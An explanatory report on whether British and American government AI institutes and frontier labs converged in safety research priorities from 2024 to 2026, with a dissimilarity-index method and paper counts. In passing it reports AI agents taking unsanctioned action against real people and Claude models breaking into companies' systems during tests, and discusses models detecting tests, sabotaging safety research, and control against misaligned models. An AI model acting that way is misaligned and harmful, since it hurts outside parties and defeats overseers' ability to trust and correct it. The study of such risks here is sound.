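# Did government and frontier-lab AI safety research priorities converge between 2024 and 2026?

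## Who decides what AI safety research is done

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Universities and non-profit groups do some of it, as do frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) and government institutes (the public bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks). Labs and institutes can often study the newest models before the public sees them. Between 2024 and 2026 both ran, funded and published safety research, but it is not obvious that they worked on the same problems, because a company and a ministry want different things from research and different people approve it.

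### The labs

The main frontier labs are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Inside a lab, safety researchers compete with product teams for computing power, engineers, and time with a model before its release. The executives who allocate these resources decide how much safety research happens and, broadly, what kind. They also control the timetable. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

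Product needs also shape labs' safety research. A model that helps a fraudster, or deletes a customer's files while tidying them, is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, so a lab would have reason to fix it even if nobody there worried about catastrophe. No customer is waiting for research on hazards from models that do not exist yet, so how much of it a lab does probably depends much more on what its leaders believe about how AI will develop.

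A lab also decides which results to publish and may withhold findings that could help competitors or attackers, so its papers may not reflect all its priorities. The same caution applies to system cards, the documents in which a lab describes a new model and the tests run on it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 Transformer article, reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by British government testers and none found by American ones. Transformer infers that the British are better at this work. That may be true, but the labs write the cards, and the American testing agreements allow for classified work whose results would probably not appear in them.

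### The institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, here called the US centre, was also founded in 2023 and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has had three names, beginning with the AI Safety Institute, and dropped the word "safety" in June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Ten other countries now have similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

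Ministers set the outer bounds of what an institute studies. When the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed UK AISI, officials explained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would gain a team on criminal misuse. Within such bounds the staff choose. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, they list what they weigh:

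- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI makes that risk particularly worse;
- whether a government-backed research organisation is the best one to deliver the solution.

The last item matters for any comparison with the labs, because an institute that applies it may pass over a problem that a lab is better placed to solve. Two organisations can therefore share a concern and still study different things.

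UK AISI used these considerations to choose six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skill that is also useful for making weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence, and societal resilience (how well society copes as AI spreads). Its staff expect the list to change as they hear from the rest of government, the security services and the public. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on 29 November 2026 UK AISI also sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter on the growing risks (AI Security Institute, 2026), and he asked it to publish the letter.

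The US centre has a narrower remit on risk and a wider one on trade and rivalry. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page that carries the centre's current name and duties, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also examines rival countries' models for backdoors and resists "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. No lab would hand that last job to its safety researchers. (The page has "SI" where older documents have "AI"; a presidential order of late September 2026 told agencies to make the switch, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.)

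The commerce secretary can redirect the American work. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the terms of earlier testing agreements with labs were changed to reflect the secretary's directives. By October the White House was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

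Budgets and hiring decide how much of a mandate turns into research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports £66m in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15m for grants to outside researchers. The US centre's allocation is $10m a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Both institutes recruit from the labs they test. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Hiring limits what an institute can study, and UK AISI pays less than the private sector.

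Governments hold results back too. UK AISI says in its agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and it omits the details of dual-use science. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. A count of public papers will therefore miss work by both governments and labs, and probably different kinds of work for each.

### What an institute cannot do

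Neither UK AISI nor the US centre can make a lab do anything. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the institute disagree about safety. Transformer found that nobody at the labs, or elsewhere in the federal government, has a legal duty to listen to the US centre. The centre had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a congressional committee advanced a bill the following month to write the centre into law.

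In September 2026, UK AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

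Governments have more power than their institutes do. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, and Transformer reported that the US centre, though part of that department, was only peripherally involved. The US and British governments kept model testing voluntary, however. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not release the text (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In an interview the same day, Narayan said that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped being enough (CNA, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*).

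An institute can choose its own research questions, but if answering one requires an unreleased model, it needs the lab's consent. An institute outside the United States may also need the US government's consent.

### Misuse and loss of control

Safety researchers commonly divide the dangers of advanced AI into two categories. In *misuse*, a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or running a fraud. The model may be working exactly as its makers designed it. In *loss of control*, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, which can cause harm that nobody intended.

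The two problems have different causes and need different remedies. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests does not stop it from taking actions nobody asked for. Making a model perfectly obedient would solve that second problem, but the model would then help anyone who gave it orders, including criminals.

Misuse and loss of control overlap in practice. UK AISI's "autonomous systems" domain covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action without meaningful oversight. The same skill can add to both risks, since a model good at attacking computer networks is useful to criminals and better equipped to get around the people in charge of it. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. UK AISI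 classifies such evaluations under misuse, but this one exposed a loss-of-control risk.

### One model, seven questions

Suppose a lab has trained but not yet released a model that writes and runs software, and an electricity company wants to use it to maintain the computers that run a power grid. Researchers in seven areas would each ask something different about the model.

*Capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, such as whether it could find a flaw in the grid's software and use it to cut the power. It does not establish whether the model would ever use that skill. By 2025 UK AISI had more than 80 automated tests of cyber skill. It also had experts probe models by hand, because the automated tests often underestimated what a sophisticated attacker could get out of a model.

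*Alignment evaluation* tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. For example, a test might check whether a model told to fix a fault by morning stays within its permissions or switches off a safety check to finish on time. In April 2026, UK AISI published an update on tests of this kind, which looked at whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as training it to refuse. For example, an employee with a grudge might ask for help blacking out a city. UK AISI tests refusals by giving a model a large set of crime-related requests and grading each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Its staff acknowledge that the tests they had run by 2025 covered only text and single requests, so a good result would be weak evidence that the model would keep refusing a persistent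 user.

*Alignment* research studies how the lab can train the model to reliably do what its developers and the electricity company intend, including in situations that the training never covered. Alignment evaluation measures the model but doesn't try to change it.

*Interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A modern model's behaviour comes from an enormous quantity of numbers set during training, not from instructions that someone wrote line by line. If the model left the safety check alone during testing, interpretability researchers would want to know whether it did so because it generally keeps to the limit or because it detected that it was being tested. Its outward behaviour may look the same in both cases.

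*AI control* concerns whether the safeguards around a model would still prevent harm, such as damage to the grid, if alignment had failed and the model were inclined to cause it. Under UK AISI's agenda, its autonomous systems team aims to establish that models either do not attempt catastrophic acts (alignment) or cannot carry them out (control).

A *safety case*, as UK AISI defined it in August 2024, is a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. For the imagined model, the safety case must show that everything known about the model gives good reason to let it run this grid. An argument that is good enough for a payroll office might fall well short here. The simplest safety case is based on inability (the model could not cut the power if it tried), and UK AISI published a template for inability arguments about cyber capabilities in November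 2024. Once a capability evaluation shows that the model could cut the power, the safety case has to rely on safeguards, alignment or control instead.

Safeguards mainly address misuse, while alignment, alignment evaluation and control mainly address loss of control. The other three address both, so a lab and an institute can each report "cyber evaluations" of the same model when one is concerned about criminals misusing it and the other about losing control of it.

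### Dated events, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2024 | The UK and US AI Safety Institutes agree to test advanced models jointly | AI Security Institute |
| 19 November 2024 | The two institutes publish a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI Security Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
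| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | MeriTalk |
| 19 February 2026 | UK AISI announces funding for 60 alignment projects | AI Security Institute |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests | CNA |
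| 3 August 2026 | The White House announces a final voluntary framework for testing AI models | Wang |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | CNA |
| 18 November 2026 | A House of Commons committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
| 29 November 2026 | UK AISI writes to the prime minister about the risks of advanced AI | AI Security Institute |

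## What convergence of priorities means and how to measure it

A research priority is a problem that gets a larger share of an organisation's money, staff or publications than other problems do. This definition doesn't depend on the organisation's size. A lab with a thousand safety researchers and an institute with a hundred have the same priorities if they divide their researchers among problems in the same proportions. If the lab cut every team by half, its priorities would stay the same, though it would do much less research. Comparing priorities can therefore show whether two organisations work on the same problems, but not whether either does enough work on them.

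### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders have to infer an organisation's priorities from what it says it will study, what it funds, what its staff work on and what it publishes, though each of these can be misleading.

Statements are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest. *Clarifying Convergence* (Pollitt, 2001) examined whether governments around the world were really adopting the same management reforms. It separated convergence in talk, official decisions, working practice and results, and argued that convergence at one stage does not imply convergence at the next. Britain, France, Belgium and Italy all adopted citizen's charters (promises about the standard of public services) between 1991 and 1993, so their decisions had converged. But the Italian charter had so little effect that it needed a relaunch in 1995, and in 1998 most Italians still could not remember hearing of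 it. Similarly, a lab and an institute might both list loss of control among their main concerns when one has forty people working on it and the other has two. Statements can also understate what an organisation does, because officials whose minister dislikes a word may stop using it but continue the work.

Funding is better evidence because it costs something. But an announced sum may cover several years or include money announced earlier, and a lab's bill for computing power is not divided by research area. It is also hard to say which spending is for safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot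 more useful to customers. The same lab may look devoted to alignment or rather uninterested in it, depending on whether all or none of the money for this work is counted as alignment spending.

Staff numbers show what people are working on now, which a budget may not. They can't be relied on when people divide their time between areas, or when a team's name no longer describes its work. They also leave out work that an institute pays outside researchers to do. They are a poor measure of effort in areas that need a lot of computing power, because five engineers with plenty of it may get further than twenty who don't have it.

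Priorities are easiest to measure by counting publications, but labs and institutes both withhold some of their work, and have more reason to do so in some areas than others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, as Delaney and colleagues point out, while publishing some research on resisting attacks would help attackers. Publication counts therefore understate the total amount of research and distort each area's share of it.

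Counting papers also requires decisions that change the result. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper the single category that fitted it best, so a paper on two subjects counts towards only one. They later corrected their first version, which had left out relevant papers because of a fault in their code. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used different categories, sorted papers with the help of an OpenAI model, and split credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. It also included research on AI products already in use, which Delaney and colleagues left out. Comparing the 2024 count with the 2025 count would therefore largely measure the change of method.

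When the four kinds of evidence conflict, money and staff should generally count for more than statements. Publications can support either, as long as the organisation has not changed its rules on what it releases.

### Convergence and its neighbours

Two organisations' priorities converge when the distance between their shares of effort across research areas falls over time. This follows the usual definition in political science. Knill (2005), in the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, defined policy convergence as any increase in similarity over a given period, whatever caused it. A claim of convergence therefore needs evidence from at least two dates, but not evidence that either side influenced the other.

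*Overlap* is the extent to which two organisations work on the same areas at a given time. If a lab and an institute both spent half their effort on evaluation in 2024 and again in 2026, their priorities overlapped considerably on evaluation but did not converge. Some political scientists use "convergence" to mean overlap. Sigelman and Buell (2004), in *Avoidance or Engagement?*, used "issue convergence" for similar emphasis by the two sides in an American presidential campaign.

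Organisations with very different priorities can cooperate. For example, an institute might send testers to a lab for a month, find faults in a model, and then return to work that the lab has no interest in. Priorities can also converge between organisations that never speak to each other.

In a *division of labour*, organisations that may share a goal take different parts of the work. One might test models while the other tries to train better ones. The shares of effort they give to each kind of work stay far apart, which may be sensible, since two organisations that converged completely could duplicate all of each other's work. Pollitt warns that people often use "convergence" as a term of approval, to suggest that everybody is moving in the right direction, but this report uses it neutrally.

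A *change of wording* is a change in how an organisation describes its research when the research itself stays the same. It can make two organisations sound closer together or further apart.

### Measuring the distance

Sociologists measure segregation in a city by comparing where two groups of people live. For each neighbourhood they take the share of the city's Black residents who live there and the share of its white residents who live there, and find the difference. The index of dissimilarity is half the sum of these differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, as Howard University's *The Dissimilarity Index as a Tool for Accountability in Ending Racial Segregation* sets out. With research areas in place of neighbourhoods, the formula is:

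D = ½ Σ|g − l|

Here g is the government's share of effort in an area, l is the labs' share in the same area, and Σ means the differences are added across all areas. Each side's shares must add up to 1. The formula halves the total because any excess in one area has a matching shortfall elsewhere, so the sum counts everything twice. D is the fraction of one side's effort that would have to move to a different area to match the other side. It is 0 if the two sides divide their effort identically and 1 if they have no area in common.

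The figures in this table are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Area (invented figures) | Government 2024 | Labs 2024 | Government 2026 | Labs 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Alignment | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Control | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Safeguards | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In 2024 the differences are 0.45, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 1.30, so D = 0.65. The government would have to move 65% of its effort, all of it into alignment, to match the labs. In 2026 the differences are 0.25, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.70, so D = 0.35. The distance falls by 0.30, which is convergence. Overlap is 1 − D, so it rises from 0.35 to 0.65.

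The same figures show how far each side moved toward the other's 2024 position. If only the government had changed its priorities, D would have fallen by 0.10, to 0.55. If only the labs had changed theirs, D would have fallen by 0.15, to 0.50.

Together these account for 0.25 of the 0.30 fall in distance. The other 0.05 comes from control research. When the government doubled its share of control research, it moved further from the labs, which were doing none. That move brought the two sides closer only once the labs took up control as well. An institute that enters a field early can therefore look as if it is diverging for a year or two, until others follow.

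### How the choice of categories changes the answer

In this imaginary case, one could reasonably group evaluation with safeguards, because both are largely about misuse, and alignment with control, because both are about misaligned models. The government's shares in 2024 are then 0.85 and 0.15 and the labs' are 0.30 and 0.70, so D = 0.55. In 2026 the government's shares are 0.65 and 0.35 and the labs' are 0.35 and 0.65, so D = 0.30. D now falls by 0.25 instead of 0.30, although the underlying research is the same.

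That is a small difference, but splitting categories can change D much more. Suppose that all evaluation in 2024 was capability evaluation, and that by 2026 the labs had switched entirely to alignment evaluation while the government had not. If the two kinds of evaluation count as separate areas, D in 2026 is 0.55 instead of 0.35, and most of the convergence disappears. If the two sides had also come to study entirely different parts of alignment, D would be 0.70, and the same budgets would show divergence.

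Merging categories can never increase D, so broad categories make overlap look larger. If the categories are so narrow that every project gets its own, no two organisations appear to overlap. No level of detail is uniquely correct, so the best a researcher can do is choose the categories before seeing the results, keep them the same for both years, and check whether a finer or coarser set reverses the conclusion.

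### Other ways the measure can mislead

Leaving out one organisation can also reverse a result. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, found that limits on sulphur in gas oil diverged across 17 countries between 1990 and 2000, but converged if she left out Bulgaria. There are only a few labs and institutes to compare, so each one could matter even more.

Averaging can also hide differences between labs. Suppose an institute divides its effort equally between evaluation and alignment, while one lab does only evaluation and another does only alignment. The labs' average matches the institute, so D = 0, but each lab is at a distance of 0.5 from the institute. Holzinger recommends comparing countries in pairs. For AI safety, this would mean calculating D separately for UK AISI and Anthropic, UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and so on, before drawing any conclusion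 about "governments" and "labs".

She also had to decide how to count cases where neither of two countries had a policy. Across 40 environmental policies in 24 countries, overall similarity fell from 0.82 in 1970 to 0.74 in 2000 when she counted a shared absence as similarity, but rose from 0.03 to 0.65 when she counted it as dissimilarity. D doesn't depend on this choice, because an area where both shares are zero adds nothing to the total.

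However, D gives equal weight to gaps that may differ in importance. In the invented figures for 2024, control and safeguards both have a gap of 0.10, but the labs do some safeguards research and no control research. *Conditions for Dialogue and Dominance in Political Campaigns* (Minozzi, 2012), which compares how rival candidates divided their advertising between issues, uses a measure that divides the gap in one area by the sum of the two shares, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Safeguards score 75 in 2024, while control scores 0 in 2024 and 86 in 2026. This measure is better for checking whether both sides have taken up a neglected area, while D is better for comparing everything they do.

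D can also stay the same when priorities shift. If the government had moved 0.10 of its effort from evaluation to safeguards in 2024, D would have stayed at 0.65, because the government's share was already above the labs' in both areas. The Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* names two more complicated indices, the Gini and the Atkinson, as the only measures of this type that satisfy four criteria for an ideal segregation index. But a reader can check D by hand, and it measures how much effort would have to move. The area-by-area figures should always accompany it.

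Small numbers of papers are probably a more serious problem in practice. If two organisations have the same priorities, split equally between four areas, and each publishes eight papers, D will average about one third by chance alone. With eighty papers each, it will average about one tenth. A young institute that publishes a few papers in its first year and many in its third can therefore appear to converge with a lab just because it has published more. The starting date also matters, because UK AISI was only a few months old at the beginning of 2024 and its early shares may reflect which teams it hired first.

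### Four hard cases

A lab that pays into a public fund for alignment research but leaves its own research unchanged is cooperating without converging. Its payment can still lower D if it is counted as government spending. For example, if the invented government of 2024 has a budget of 100 and a lab adds 10 to its alignment fund, counting the full 110 as government spending lowers D from 0.65 to 0.56, though the government has moved none of its own money. The same question arises for the Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for outside research, because it takes both company and public money. The sensible rule is to attribute spending to whoever decides what it pays for, and then to recalculate D without the company's contribution. If D no longer falls, the contribution shows that the lab was willing to help, but it shows little about how either side ranks its own problems.

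If an institute instead changes its name but keeps its teams, its shares of effort stay the same, and D should too. But D may appear to change if a researcher classifies projects by their labels. In the invented figures for 2026, suppose officials start to describe all their control research as security safeguards. A researcher who relied on the new label would put control at zero and safeguards at 0.40, and would calculate D as 0.50 instead of 0.35. Classifying projects by what they do avoids this mistake. A new name may still be an early sign of real change, since it can affect who applies for jobs and which proposals get approved, but the change should later show up in staff and spending.

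Convergence is harder to judge when both sides turn to the same new danger. If an alarming incident in 2025 led the government and the labs each to move a fifth of their effort to a new area devoted to it, cutting everything else in proportion, D would fall from 0.65 to 0.52. This would be convergence even if neither side paid any attention to the other, since Knill lists independent responses to the same problem among the ordinary causes of convergence. The common cause would be a reason to doubt that one side influenced the other, but they would still have converged. If the government then builds tests for the danger while the labs try to train it away, the government puts a larger share of its effort into evaluation and the labs put a larger share into alignment. The two sides may then be further apart in method while worrying about the same danger. A researcher would have to classify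 the work by both danger and method, and might have to report convergence in the dangers studied and divergence in the methods used.

Finally, an institute may deliberately fund what labs neglect. As Delaney and colleagues rightly point out, funders who ignore what companies are already researching may waste money duplicating it. They suggest that funders might back different approaches, so that safety does not depend on the labs' choices alone. An institute that takes this advice keeps D high on purpose. It is dividing the labour with the labs, so by the definition used here it has not converged with them, however closely it follows their work or agrees with them about the risks. If the labs later take up the subject, D may fall, as it did for control in the worked example. If the institute then moves on to another neglected subject, D may rise again, which would be a success for the institute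 and evidence against convergence.

### What would count against convergence

The clearest evidence against convergence would be a gap between government and lab research priorities that stayed the same or grew between 2024 and 2026, measured by money or staff in the same categories both years. High overlap in 2026 would not show convergence if overlap had been just as high in 2024. Similar speeches, joint announcements or testing agreements would not show it either, unless the two sides' own research had also moved closer together.

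A measured fall in D would also be weak evidence of convergence if it vanished when a researcher removed one large grant or one organisation, or if it was no bigger than chance would produce from a handful of papers. It would be weak too if it appeared only in broad categories, with the government and the labs studying different problems within each one. If D fell for Britain but grew for the United States, the right conclusion would be that the British government converged with the labs and the US government did not. Averaging the two results would hide that difference.

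If an institute stops publishing, as ABC News reported of the US centre in 2026, a count of papers cannot show whether its priorities moved toward the labs' or away from them. Only budgets, staff lists or the accounts of people who work there could show which.

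## What the labs chose to research

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and wrote code to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They included papers that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. This excluded research on repairing systems already in use, on technical tools for regulators, and on strengthening society's defences, such as using AI to protect computer networks.

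They sorted the papers into eleven categories based on published research agendas and conversations with experts. They read each title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge an answer | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
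| Robustness | Keep models behaving well when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to accumulate money, access or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Make a model's answers match the information it holds | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build AI by other methods that allow firmer guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
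| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models with a deliberate flaw in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Of the 80 papers, 50 are about human feedback or interpretability. Only nine are about safety evaluations, although these were already a key focus of government research.

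The zeros are a little misleading. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that was explicitly about control, so hardly anybody was publishing on it in mid-2024. The count also understates the labs' multi-agent research. DeepMind had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but its papers in this area were left out because, for example, their titles contained none of the search terms or their first authors were from other institutions.

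The labs also differed from one another in ways the totals don't show. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, or roughly two thirds (the paper gives the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another). An institute that did a lot of interpretability research in 2024 would have been closer to Anthropic than to the other two labs.

### What a company gains from safety research

Delaney and colleagues also considered why a company would choose one area over another. They asked whether research in each area would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff. Reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for all three companies when they began, but it is hard to predict from that motive which problems they would work on, and it may weaken as more money is at stake.

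Human feedback has the strongest commercial case because it makes chatbots less likely to insult people or produce something illegal, and much better at working out what a user wants. But that incentive applies to only some research on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that already work over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

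Companies have almost no commercial reason to build model organisms, which are fairly simple models that researchers give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it, much as biologists study human diseases in mice. This research doesn't directly benefit customers, and news that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm them. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own lab may also find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim.

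The incentives for multi-agent research are weak for a different reason. When several companies' systems interact badly, it may be hard to tell who is to blame. A company might also not want to advertise control techniques, which assume that its own models could be working against it.

Companies have good reasons to research evaluations, since they want to show that their products are safe and to influence the tests that regulators adopt. But they also benefit from tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it could be worthwhile for governments and philanthropists to support evaluation research regardless of how much the labs were doing, although elsewhere they warn funders against duplicating companies' work. A government that followed their advice on evaluations would be deliberately overlapping with the labs.

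Interpretability research is harder to explain by incentives. Most customers would not notice progress in it, and its economic benefits are indirect. It may help a company hire good researchers, but Delaney and colleagues concede that the large number of papers may simply reflect Anthropic's values and history.

They predicted that the labs would do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They did not expect incentives to shift much in favour of model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, though they said Anthropic, which had pioneered model organisms, might continue that work anyway.

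### A wider count of papers

Strauss and colleagues counted many more papers over a longer period. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 1,178, 383 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 from six American universities.

The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of unreleased models. They paid less attention to bias, which by then was studied mostly at universities. In February 2025, British ministers also put bias outside UK AISI's focus, so the companies and the British government were both moving away from it.

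Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk subjects, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers matched. Eight were about misinformation and six about behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, while none dealt with addiction to chatbots. The share was only 6% for the universities, so this looks more like a weakness of the whole field than of companies in particular. A keyword search will miss papers that use different words.

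Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a concern about existential risk that leads researchers to see the model itself as the danger and neglect how people use it. They acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. Such work may never lead to a paper, so their count probably understates it.

The two counts are not a before and an after, because the longer period contains all of the shorter one and adds only eight months at the end. Strauss and colleagues also drew on the earlier dataset for Anthropic and OpenAI papers, so agreement between the counts is not independent confirmation. They grouped all of Google with DeepMind, whereas Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain, a separate research group, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. The counts also differ in their companies, categories and rules for giving credit, so joining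 them into one series would show changes in the labs' research that never happened.

The larger dataset also omits the final version of an influential OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. It includes only an earlier version with no recorded citations. The final version had about 13,000, which would have increased the citation total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research by nearly three quarters. The comparisons of influence are therefore less reliable than the counts of papers.

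No count of safety papers by individual lab seems to exist for the period after March 2025, but there are broader counts. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, found that leading AI conferences published about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, and that their share of all papers rose from about 9% to 12%. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gathered 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025 to compare research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by year and venue. These figures describe the field as a whole, and an individual lab could have moved in the opposite direction.

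Delaney and colleagues published their list of papers and their code, so a researcher could still produce the missing series by sorting newer papers into the same eleven categories.

### Which neglected areas became active

Research agendas and individual publications can show whether a lab has taken up an area, but without a recent count they can't show what share of its effort the area receives.

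Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in January 2025, describes open problems that members of the company's alignment team considered important. These include more established subjects, such as evaluation and robustness, as well as control and the governance of groups of AI agents, the two areas with no papers in the 2024 count.

However, the team warned that the list did not describe Anthropic's own work, and that it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the problems. Some may have been included because Anthropic was neglecting them. The document is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic wanted other people to do. For example, the team recommended that tests of whether models can help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons take place in secure laboratories, in coordination with governments.

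*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. It sets aside accidental mistakes by AI systems, because ordinary engineering practices such as testing should make severe ones rare. It also sets aside "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, because a developer can do much less about those by itself. The approach includes control as a second line of defence in case alignment fails.

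The document also suggests that profit is not the only reason for the gaps in the 2024 count. Shah and colleagues thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred techniques that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. They recognised that other approaches might offer firmer theoretical guarantees, but it was unclear whether these would be ready in time. This concern would give even a noncommercial lab a reason to neglect safety by design.

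Control is the clearest example of a research area that was empty in 2024 and is now active. By 2025 Google DeepMind had a team called Loss of Control that worked on control and alignment evaluations, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field. In June 2026 the lab announced a plan for controlling its own AI agents, which Fortune covered in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Anthropic published control research on its alignment blog in November 2025 and June 2026. Delaney and colleagues had predicted this growth.

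Delaney and colleagues' predictions were less accurate for model organisms, which accounted for one paper in their count. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic's blog carried at least seven posts about research that built or used model organisms. One introduced a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that researchers can use to practise detecting misalignment. The expected damage to its reputation evidently did not deter Anthropic. Anthropic may be the exception that Delaney and colleagues allowed for, since there is much less evidence that other labs followed.

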